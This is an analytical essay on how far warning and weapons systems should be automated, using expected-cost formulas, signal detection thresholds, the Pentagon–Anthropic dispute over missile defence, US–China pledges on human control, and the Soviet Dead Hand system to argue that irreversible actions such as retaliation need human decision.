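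"Recommend" is the hardest step to place in the table. It ranks low because a recommendation does nothing by itself, but the harm it can cause depends on what the aid recommends and how readily people reject it. Advice to retaliate, given to a president with less than 10 minutes to decide, could do more damage than an automatic order to start bomber engines. For irreversible actions, an aid that lists the options and their consequences is safer than one that recommends an option.

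Protective steps can be reversed, but they can still cause harm. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii took 38 minutes to withdraw a mistaken missile alert that they had sent to residents' phones. The other side can also see nuclear forces going on alert, and its officers may respond in kind. Closing a bunker's doors doesn't carry that risk, so a designer can reasonably automate the doors and have a person decide whether to put bombers on alert.

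### Why interception and retaliation call for different answers

Asking a person to confirm each action catches some mistakes and costs some time. Let q be the share of the aid's alarms that are false, c the share of those false alarms that a reviewer would catch, F the harm of acting on a false alarm, and D the extra harm that a real attack does because the response had to wait. Review is worth the delay when

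q × c × F > (1 − q) × D

If one alarm in 10 is false and the reviewer catches half of those, review is worthwhile only if the harm from acting on a false alarm (F) is more than 18 times the harm review causes when an attack is real (D). The share of false alarms the reviewer catches (c) is uncertain, because it depends on whether the reviewer has information the aid lacks and enough time to use it. D includes the harm from delay and, if the reviewer sometimes dismisses a real attack, the harm from that too.

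A ship's gun facing a missile one mile away falls well short of 18. Waiting could destroy the ship and kill several hundred sailors, and the worst mistake would be to shoot down an aircraft full of people, a loss of about the same size. When the missile is eight miles away, the crew may still have time to check and then shoot. In that case D is close to zero, and review makes sense even though a mistake would be no worse than before. A ship can therefore need a person's approval to fire at long range and an automatic gun at short range.

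A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons drew a similar distinction. It required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. The review requirement did not cover supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

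Unlike an interceptor, a retaliatory strike cannot stop warheads already in flight, though it might save some people by destroying weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. The threat of retaliation is useful mainly for deterring the attack beforehand. If a country has submarines at sea, waiting puts its silo missiles at risk but leaves it able to retaliate hours or days later. D is therefore limited, while F is a nuclear war that the country would have started by mistake. No plausible value of q or c justifies skipping the review.

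### What a mistaken interception costs

Automating missile defence is riskier than people sometimes assume. It is meant to destroy only weapons, but it destroys whatever the system has classified as a weapon. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg also believed they were defending their ships. People approved all these shots, so requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that such mistakes will be prevented either.

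Even a shot that hits nothing uses up an interceptor. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a perpetual shortage of expensive interceptors such as the Patriot, which forces operators to decide quickly when and where to use them. An enemy who knows that a battery fires automatically can send cheap drones or decoys to empty it before the real attack.

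On timing alone, the case for automation is strongest for boost-phase defence, which means hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit for this purpose. Assume that sensors need 60 seconds to detect an ICBM and establish a track, that its engines burn for three minutes, and that an interceptor averages 5 kilometres per second (ignoring acceleration and altitude). An interceptor fired as soon as the track is established can travel 600 kilometres before the engines stop. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, that distance falls to 450 kilometres, and if approval takes 60 seconds, it falls to 300.

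The number of interceptors needed to keep one always within range is roughly proportional to the inverse square of their reach, which shrinks while a person decides. Against a fast-burning missile, 30 seconds of human judgement would require about 1.8 times as many interceptors in orbit, and 60 seconds four times as many. Against a missile that burns for five minutes, the same delays would require only about 1.3 and 1.8 times as many. The case for automation is therefore partly about cost, and it is much stronger against fast-burning missiles.

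Boost phase is also when the system has the least information about where a missile is going, and a weapons test or satellite launch can look much like the start of an attack. An automatic defence could shoot down another country's space rocket, possibly with a crew aboard, and that country might take the shot as the opening of a war. Keeping the system off in peacetime and having a senior commander activate it for a limited time against particular launch areas can reduce this risk. A person would set the conditions for firing hours in advance, and the software would apply them. The commander's judgement of the political situation would be very important, because nobody would review individual shots.

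### What the Pentagon is asking for

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to Peck, DIU wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, location data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of threats from space and missiles. DIU considers existing tools poor at telling closely spaced objects apart and at keeping their models of threats current.

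The software would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for three kinds of workflow. With an analyst in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a person stops it. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to other machines, and DIU wants fast connections to command-and-control software for that purpose. DIU treats human involvement as a setting the user can change. This suits a tool with many uses, but someone still has to decide which alerts go into which workflow. A confidence score can help with that decision only if it matches how often alerts are right, so that alerts marked 90 per cent are right about nine times in 10.

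DIU allows at most five seconds, and prefers two, between receiving data and displaying results. Five seconds is negligible in an ICBM's flight of almost 30 minutes, but on a destroyer with 9 to 15 seconds to decide, it would take a third to more than half of that time. The limit also excludes the time a person needs to read and understand the alert.

Peck reports numerical targets for speed and data volume, but for accuracy he reports only a demand for "significant" improvement over existing systems and gives no maximum false-alarm rate. DIU also hopes to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If the tool finds such patterns, an analyst in the loop will have trouble checking its reasoning and may be able to check only the underlying sensor data.

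The request fits a wider push to adopt AI in the military. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to do so with wartime urgency, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. His strategy included a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. In it, he also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He accepted that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

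That comparison of risks may hold for detection, where a better tool could save minutes and an error is easy to reverse, but it fails for any step that people cannot undo. A single military-wide rule on speed does not distinguish between these cases.

### The dispute between Emil Michael and Dario Amodei

The question of who may approve an interception came up between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if its models could stop missiles heading for the United States.

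The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), people familiar with the administration recall him replying that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official quoted by the Inquirer described the reply as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it had proposed would have allowed missile defence, and people familiar with its view said it had offered an explicit exception for it.

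The accounts differ even on the setting. Albergotti places the exchange in early December and describes hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, while the Inquirer places it in January and describes an ICBM. There may have been two conversations, or one that people remember differently. No transcript is public, so outsiders cannot tell which account of Amodei's words is right.

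In February, Amodei repeated to Hegseth that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. He said he objected to autonomous weapons because current AI was not reliable enough to power them without endangering troops and civilians. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but would not let a supplier restrict lawful operations. Both sides thus accepted automated interception but disagreed about who should set limits on other uses. Trump later ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology.

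The hypothetical does show that permissions have to be settled beforehand and built into the system, because a flight time of at most half an hour leaves no time to negotiate them with a company, a lawyer or an ally during an attack. According to Albergotti's summary, the law journal Lawfare objected that a defence secretary and a chief executive were negotiating such rules when Congress should be setting them. Neither account explains what a language model would contribute to an interception, which is a problem of tracking and guidance that specialised software already handles.

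### What governments have promised about human control

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Their statement did not cover software that detects a launch, scores the threat or recommends a response, and it included no way to check that either side was complying.

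In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. The fullest account of what they agreed is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

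Bessent described the agreement in two ways. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Read literally, the first description would rule out automatic guns like the one that saved the USS Gravely. The second would probably allow them, but it does not make clear whether shooting down another country's ICBM is a major military action.

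Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Without a text, the two governments could do very different things and each believe it was keeping the promise.

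American law is also narrower than it may sound. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy statement carries no penalty. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

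The Pentagon's promise to keep a human in the loop has become less specific about attack warnings. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" plausibly covers attack warnings. In early 2026 a senior defence official told reporters that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that nobody was considering handing this decision to AI. This wording may have been shorthand, but it covers only the final choice, so a designer who relied on it would find no limit on automating the warning that reaches the president.

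The Inquirer lists France, the United Kingdom, China and the United States as having promised human involvement in nuclear decisions. The other five countries with nuclear weapons, including Russia, are not on the list.

163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding. Separate talks on rules for these weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In late 2025, more than 110 states voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

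### Why a state might automate retaliation anyway

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation, with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system was programmed to treat the leaders as dead and give launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. The system responded to explosions rather than warnings, so a false missile track could not have triggered it.

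That feature gives some support to the defensive argument for such a system, because leaders who are sure their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, have called for the United States to build its own version. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time for a human response, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before anyone could give an order.

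Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, analyse a more aggressive motive for automation, which is to make nuclear threats believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would lead to the destruction of the country that made it. Brinkmanship between nuclear powers resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. They argue that a leader who hands a launch decision to a computer does something similar, since a computer does not fear the consequences and takes them into account only if someone programs it to.

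Survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public tested this idea. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Some read an ambiguous threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable than the ambiguous one and made respondents more willing to back down. All three studies produced some evidence that automation added to this effect, but the paper calls that evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

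*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states the result more strongly and omits that qualification, but the more cautious version is the better guide. The respondents also took it as given that the system existed and worked as Russia described. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had no hidden way to switch the system off. They cannot inspect its software, but they might not dare to assume that the government was bluffing.

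The threats had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, although the Members of Parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for the possibility that an adversary will build an automated launch system, but they do not recommend building one.

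Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest which adversaries those might be. The more a country fears that a first strike would leave it unable to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation becomes. Its D, as defined above, is larger because it may have no submarines at sea that could retaliate. A regime that fears a coup has another reason to automate, since a few trusted people could then control the weapons without depending on many officers. Outsiders would also find these governments hard to influence.

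### The objections to automated retaliation

The simplest objection to giving the system launch authority is that it may be wrong and nobody will be able to stop it. In 1983 Petrov rejected a satellite warning that carried the computer's highest reliability rating. A program with launch authority and the same inputs would have treated that rating as grounds to fire. Better AI might make such errors rarer, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who expect it to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning. But this supports using AI to detect attacks, not to decide whether to retaliate. Retaliation would still be irreversible with a more accurate detector, and designers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test one.

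Biased data is another danger. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it information selected to confirm what officials already believed about American aggression. Its output contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. The program did not control weapons, and people could still check its estimates against other evidence.

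An automated system can act too fast for people to correct its mistakes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city destroyed in a mistaken retaliation would not. If two countries both automated their retaliation, one system's mistake could set off the other before either government understood what was happening.

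An automated system would also be a target for hackers, who might want to trigger it or to disable it before a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games, played by officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Keeping the system off the internet is not enough to protect it, since the Stuxnet computer attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility that was offline.

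The objections are weaker against a system like Perimeter that waits for nuclear explosions and then leaves the choice to an officer, because explosions are much harder to misidentify than a missile track. But an earthquake or an industrial accident combined with a communications failure might satisfy some of its conditions, and the officer in the bunker would have no one to consult. A country that wants to be sure it can retaliate can get most of the benefit from submarines, hardened communications and a clear order of succession, all of which leave the decision with people who can wait.

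### Reviewing the whole system

Keeping the launch decision under human control does not determine what AI may do beforehand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams, argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and so can influence how leaders interpret a warning. If AI also speeds up a crisis so much that people need it to keep up, it is unclear how much control they still have.

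Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that engineers could test it adequately and that human judgement would remain central. Williams doubts that any of these assumptions is still safe. Many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, and its developers generally do not understand nuclear operations.

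The proposal would be most useful if reviewers first listed every automated step and what depends on it. An engineer may automate an alert because it only informs an analyst, but the alert may later feed a program that recommends options, or a software update may change how often it goes off. The president would still make the launch decision, so neither change would break a promise of human control. A reviewer who traced the alert from the sensor to the briefing could find such changes and require a person's approval wherever the consequences had become harder to undo.

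## Setting the alarm threshold

Once people have decided which steps an alarm will trigger, the designer has to choose how strong the evidence must be before the aid raises the alarm. Signal detection theory is the standard method for making this choice. According to Scurich, John and Burns in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, researchers developed it for radar in the Second World War. Others have since applied it to medical tests, weather forecasts and fraud detection.

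### Sensitivity and the threshold

Suppose the aid reduces each event to a single reading, and a higher reading looks more like an attack. Harmless events, such as sunlight on clouds, do not all give the same reading. They spread around an average, and real attacks spread around a higher one. If both spreads are bell curves of the same width, a single number describes how well the sensor tells them apart. That number is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

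d′ = (average reading in an attack − average reading without one) / standard deviation

Some harmless events give higher readings than some attacks. The alarm threshold falls within this overlap, and the aid raises an alarm for every reading above it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the opposite.

Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, because it moves the curves further apart. With the threshold halfway between the two averages and a d′ of 1, the aid misses 31 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm for 31 per cent of harmless events. Both figures fall to 16 per cent when d′ is 2 and to 2.3 per cent when it is 4. Scurich and colleagues list published d′ values of about 1 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2 for the blood test for prostate cancer. Researchers rarely report a value of 3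 or more.

### A numerical example

The figures in this example are invented. A warning system has one sensor, which picks up 1,000 ambiguous events a year. The base rate, or the probability that an event is an attack before considering its reading, is one in a million, which works out to one attack every 1,000 years on average. Readings average 0 for harmless events and 4 for attacks, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the sensor's d′ is 4.

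The number of events is plausible. In *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, Blair (2007) writes that American warning crews have to assess a possible threat almost daily and sometimes more than once a day. The sensitivity is high compared with that of the tests above, though a missile's exhaust plume may be easier to recognise than a tumour.

| Alarm threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real, at a base rate of one in a million | Alarms that are real, at a base rate of 1% |
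|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | about 23 a year | 1 in 23,000 | 30% |
| 3 | 84.1% | about 1.3 a year | 1 in 1,600 | 86% |
| 4 | 50% | one in about 32 years | 1 in 64 | 99.4% |

The figure of one in 23,000 can be derived from a hypothetical billion events, of which a thousand are attacks. A threshold of 2 catches 977 of the attacks, but 2.3 per cent of the harmless events also exceed it. That makes nearly 23 million false alarms, or about 23,000 for each attack caught. Raising the threshold to 4 removes almost all of the false alarms, but half of all attacks then go unreported, and 63 out of 64 alarms are still false.

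This happens even though the sensor is excellent. A randomly chosen attack would produce a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless event 99.8 per cent of the time. The sensor would need a d′ of about 6.8 to catch 97.7 per cent of attacks and have half of its alarms be real.

The last column uses a base rate of 1 per cent, as might apply in a severe crisis. The sensor and the thresholds are the same, but an alarm at a threshold of 4 is now almost certainly real. An alarm's reliability therefore depends on the base rate, and a manufacturer cannot state it without assuming one.

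Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes how developers and operators can disagree about the same machine. In her example, a scanner checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, of which 100 contain explosives. It catches 90 of the 100 and raises an alarm for only 5 per cent of the harmless items, which pleases its developers, but its operators get 590 alarms, of which 500 are false. Operators may respond by ignoring such a system or turning it off, as someone had done with an audible alarm on the USS Stark before an Iraqi aircraft attacked the ship.

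### Finding the best threshold

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. Let P be the posterior probability, meaning the probability of an attack after taking both the reading and the base rate into account. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no attack (F in the earlier inequality for human review), and B the benefit of acting when there is one. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

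P × B > (1 − P) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) × B turns this into a condition on the odds of an attack:

P / (1 − P) > C / B

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives those odds. They equal the odds before the reading, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, L. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is in an attack than without one. Substituting this into the condition gives the rule for acting:

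L > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give the same rule in terms of four costs. C is the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct rejection, and B is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit. The subtraction matters because the outcome can be very bad even after a hit. If a disease has no effective treatment, a doctor who misses it does little extra harm, however bad the disease is. Likewise, a warning has a large B only if someone can act usefully on it.

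In the numerical example, the likelihood ratio L of a reading x is e^(4x − 8). It is 1 for a reading of 2, which is equally likely with or without an attack, and about 3,000 for a reading of 4. If the base rate is one in a million and B is 1,000 times C, L must exceed 1,000, which takes a reading above about 3.7. An aid with this threshold catches 61 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm about once a decade. If B and C were equal, the best threshold would be about 5.5, and the aid would miss 93 per cent of attacks. This seemingly absurd result follows from treating a false alarm as being as bad as a missed attack when attacks are so rare.

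Kaivanto and Steel use a tuberculosis test to show how much the best threshold depends on the base rate. They assume a d′ of 1 and treat a false positive as 1/400 as bad as a missed case. At an American base rate of 0.05 per cent, the best threshold flags 1.6 per cent of healthy people and catches 14 per cent of cases. At the rate of 0.87 per cent found in Zambia's Lusaka province, the best threshold flags 78 per cent of healthy people and catches 96 per cent of cases.

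An auditor can also use the rule in reverse, to calculate what ratio of B to C would justify an existing threshold. In the numerical example, a threshold of 2 is best only if B is a million times C, and a threshold of 4 only if B is about 335 times C. The people who chose the threshold may never have considered either ratio. Kaivanto and Steel stress that the calculation shows the values that would justify a choice, which need not be the chooser's motives. Officials can still decide whether to accept the ratio.

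### A separate threshold for each action

Rearranging the condition on P gives the lowest probability of attack at which an action is worthwhile, p*:

p* = C / (C + B)

Each action has its own C and B, so each needs its own threshold. The table extends the example to four actions, using invented values.

| Action | C : B | p* | Reading needed at a base rate of one in a million | Reading needed at a base rate of 1% |
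|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a duty crew to check | 1 : 100,000 | 0.001% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Send people to shelters | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Fire an interceptor | 1 : 4 | 20% | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Retaliate | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% | 7.2 | 4.9 |

A reading of 4 is enough to send people to shelters, even though the attack is probably not real. It is far too weak to justify retaliation, which needs a likelihood ratio a million times higher than sheltering. Fewer than one in 1,000 real attacks would give a reading as high as 7.2. Even at the crisis base rate, an alarm that is real 99.4 per cent of the time leaves one chance in 160 that retaliation would start a nuclear war by mistake.

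These figures are still biased towards retaliation, because they assume that it has some benefit. If striking back before the warheads land saves nobody, B is zero and p* is 100 per cent, a level of certainty no sensor can provide. The retaliation row is only a guide to how sure a president would need to be, since software should not retaliate at all.

A warning does so little harm that even a low probability of attack can justify one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models when an intelligence analyst should warn a leader, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. In December 1941 the probability of each possible Japanese attack was fairly low, but the consequences were grave. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was also informative, but analysts misread it.

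A designer should apply these thresholds to the reading itself. With a threshold of 4, an alarm has on average a 1 in 64 chance of being real, but a reading of exactly 4 has only a 1 in 335 chance. If the aid reports only "alarm", the next person can't see that difference, and they may be considering a more drastic action.

### Faults that look like strong evidence

If readings follow a bell curve, very high ones are almost impossible without an attack. In the example, a harmless event produces a reading above 6 about once in a billion times. Real warning systems do not behave like this, because a fault can produce a reading of any size. In 1979, test data put 1,400 missiles on NORAD's screens, and a higher threshold could not have prevented that false alarm.

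Suppose that one event in 10,000, or one every 10 years in the example, involves a fault that looks exactly like a massive attack. Even the most extreme reading then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 10,000, because the fault produces the same reading that often without an attack. At a base rate of one in a million, the posterior probability of an attack cannot exceed 1 per cent, which is enough for sheltering but well below the 20 per cent needed to fire an interceptor. At the crisis base rate, the limit is 99 per cent, which is still too low for retaliation.

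One such fault in 10 years is fewer than NORAD had in 1979 and 1980 alone. A designer who estimates the false-alarm rate only from ordinary sensor noise will therefore be far too confident in the strongest alarms. Past this limit, raising the threshold only adds misses, and the aid needs evidence from a source that the same fault cannot affect.

### Theatre and strategic warning

American missile warning already uses different standards for different actions. Under the policy of "assured" warning, the theatre system accepts more false reports in return for speed. For strategic warning, which goes to national leaders, the 2011 instruction quoted by Hayes says "there is little room for error" and requires unambiguous reports.

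The theatre system mainly supports passive defence, such as getting troops into shelters. Troops lose some time and sleep to a false report, but a report that arrives after the missile is useless, so C is small and B is large. The instruction also reduces the harm from false reports by requiring the unit responsible to cancel them immediately, in a data message and by voice. A strategic warning may lead to a conference with the president, where the worst possible mistake would do vastly more harm.

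The two systems share satellites and a control station, so a report made to the looser standard could reach people who expect the stricter one. The instruction defines an error called mistyping, which includes putting a theatre missile in the wrong warning category. Operators have to get the type right because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". An aid should therefore label each alarm with the standard it met, and should never let a theatre alarm count as a strategic one without a fresh assessment.

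A system with a given d′ cannot avoid nearly all false alarms and also catch nearly every attack at the first sign of one. Strategic warning comes closer to doing both by collecting more evidence, but this leaves the president less time, a drawback that is not apparent from the wording of the strategic standard.

### Nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of one in a million is invented, and no one can measure the real one because no state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed country with nuclear missiles. Even sixty years without an attack, at 1,000 harmless events a year, would be compatible (at the 95 per cent confidence level) with a base rate as high as one in 20,000. At that rate, an alarm with a threshold of 4 would be real 44 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 64 in the original example.

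Records of past wars are another possible source for the chance of attack. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe) applies the likelihood-ratio rule to warnings of attack and measures losses in combat deaths. From records of wars between 1816 and 2007, it estimates an 8.8 per cent chance each year of an attack on NATO. Spread over the example's 1,000 events, this would make 58 per cent of alarms real at a threshold of 4. But the estimate covers wars of every kind, most of them fought without missiles, so it is much too high for a sudden nuclear strike. It is more useful for showing how much the result can change when experts use different historical records.

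Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, treat such probabilities as degrees of belief. They acknowledge that the figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence, and ask how prudent leaders should respond. Averaging the possible figures does not solve the problem. If someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the base rate is one in a million and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand, their average is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate they think is probably wrong.

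Intelligence analysts can still improve on a guess. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* names strategic warning, the search for signs that an attack is coming, as an area where the theorem could complement other methods. An aid can show its conclusion for several base rates. If sheltering is justified at all of them, nobody needs to settle the disagreement. If an action is justified only at the highest, the people deciding should know that they are relying on a political judgement about the enemy as well as the sensor data.

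### Who decides what the errors cost

The costs are harder still, because they are moral judgements. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable balance between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". Kaivanto and Steel trace the argument to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that how sure we must be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Their formula shows what follows from a given set of costs, but they leave open how to choose the costs.

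The choice of which deaths to count matters a great deal. Standley and colleagues count combat deaths, leaving out civilians, who would make up most of the dead in a nuclear war. A government that counted only its own citizens would get a lower C for a mistaken strike than one that counted everybody, but C would still be enormous because the other side would probably strike back.

Engineers often avoid the question by fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate. In the example, a limit of one false alarm per decade gives a threshold of 3.7. But that threshold is best only if missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so an engineer who sets this limit has made a moral judgement without discussing it.

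Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, argued against Rudner that scientists can simply report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting claims. This is good advice for an aid that briefs a president, who can personally weigh the consequences. It doesn't work for an alarm, which either sounds or stays silent, so someone has to set the threshold in advance. That should be an official who can answer for the choice, since a software supplier cannot.

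Organisations can also shift a threshold without changing the software. According to Blair, American warning crews were supposed to give a preliminary assessment within three minutes. In two major false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to sort out contradictory indications, and both immediately lost their posts. Crews who know this have a personal reason to give a quick verdict, however harmful the designers assumed each kind of error would be.

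### When a crisis raises the base rate

Blair, the former missile launch officer, spent years studying how people revise their beliefs about an attack. *The Logic of Intelligence Failure*, published by Outside the Beltway, quotes at length his essay on the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. In the essay, he argued that analysts are right to start from their existing beliefs and adjust them using Bayes' theorem. Critics had called analysts dogmatic for not responding to the first alarm, but Blair replied that even perfectly logical analysts typically need 10 or 20 reviews of the evidence before their beliefs match reality.

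Suppose an enemy is preparing to attack, but analysts initially put the probability of this at one in 1,000, and each report has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A report of an attack multiplies the odds by four, and a report of no attack divides them by four. If four in every five reports are right, the probability is only 6 per cent after five reports, but 80 per cent after 10 and 99.6 per cent after 15.

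Bad luck can also mislead analysts. PJ Media's *Changing Our Minds About Iran* (2007) quotes a similar analysis, which warns that a run of false alarms could bring decision-makers "perilously close to a high-confidence wrong judgment". If they start with a 1 per cent probability of an attack and there is no attack, four wrong reports in a row raise that probability to 72 per cent. If the reports are independent, this happens about once in 625 times.

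Blair's argument is that repeated reviews eventually correct errors in the starting belief, which is reassuring for intelligence work that lasts months. The argument is alarming for missile warning, because a flight of less than 30 minutes leaves no time for 10 three-minute reviews, so the starting belief may determine the outcome.

NORAD's procedures gave that belief great influence. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's 1993 account, in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment, so international tension plus a false alarm from one type of sensor could convince NORAD that an attack was under way. NORAD could even count the loss of a sensor as a positive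 indication, because saboteurs might have caused it.

It was reasonable for NORAD to take tension into account, but the two-out-of-three rule is a poor way to do it because it counts strong and weak evidence equally. In the numerical example, going from normal times to a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10,000. An alarm at a threshold of 4 multiplies them by nearly 16,000 on average, but one at a threshold of 2 multiplies them by only 43. A crisis plus the weaker alarm would satisfy the rule, even though the probability of an attack would be 30 per cent. An aid that multiplied likelihood ratios would not assign high confidence in this case.

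Multiplying can overstate the probability of an attack if the aid uses its past alarms to raise the base rate. After one alarm at a threshold of 2, the probability in the crisis rises from 1 to 30 per cent. If the aid then uses 30 per cent as the base rate, a second alarm raises the probability to 95 per cent. This is correct only if the two alarms are independent evidence about the same attack. In 1983 Petrov's computer reported five missiles one after another, all apparently because of the same sunlight. An aid that treated those reports as independent would have put the probability of an attack close to 100 per cent when there was no attack.

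The feedback loop can also involve the adversary. In the example, the best threshold for sheltering falls from 3.7 to 1.4 in the crisis, and false alarms rise from about one a decade to one every five days. If each false alarm made bomber crews start their engines, the adversary might put its own forces on alert, which the first country would take as confirmation. The base rate might really have risen by then, partly because of the warning systems.

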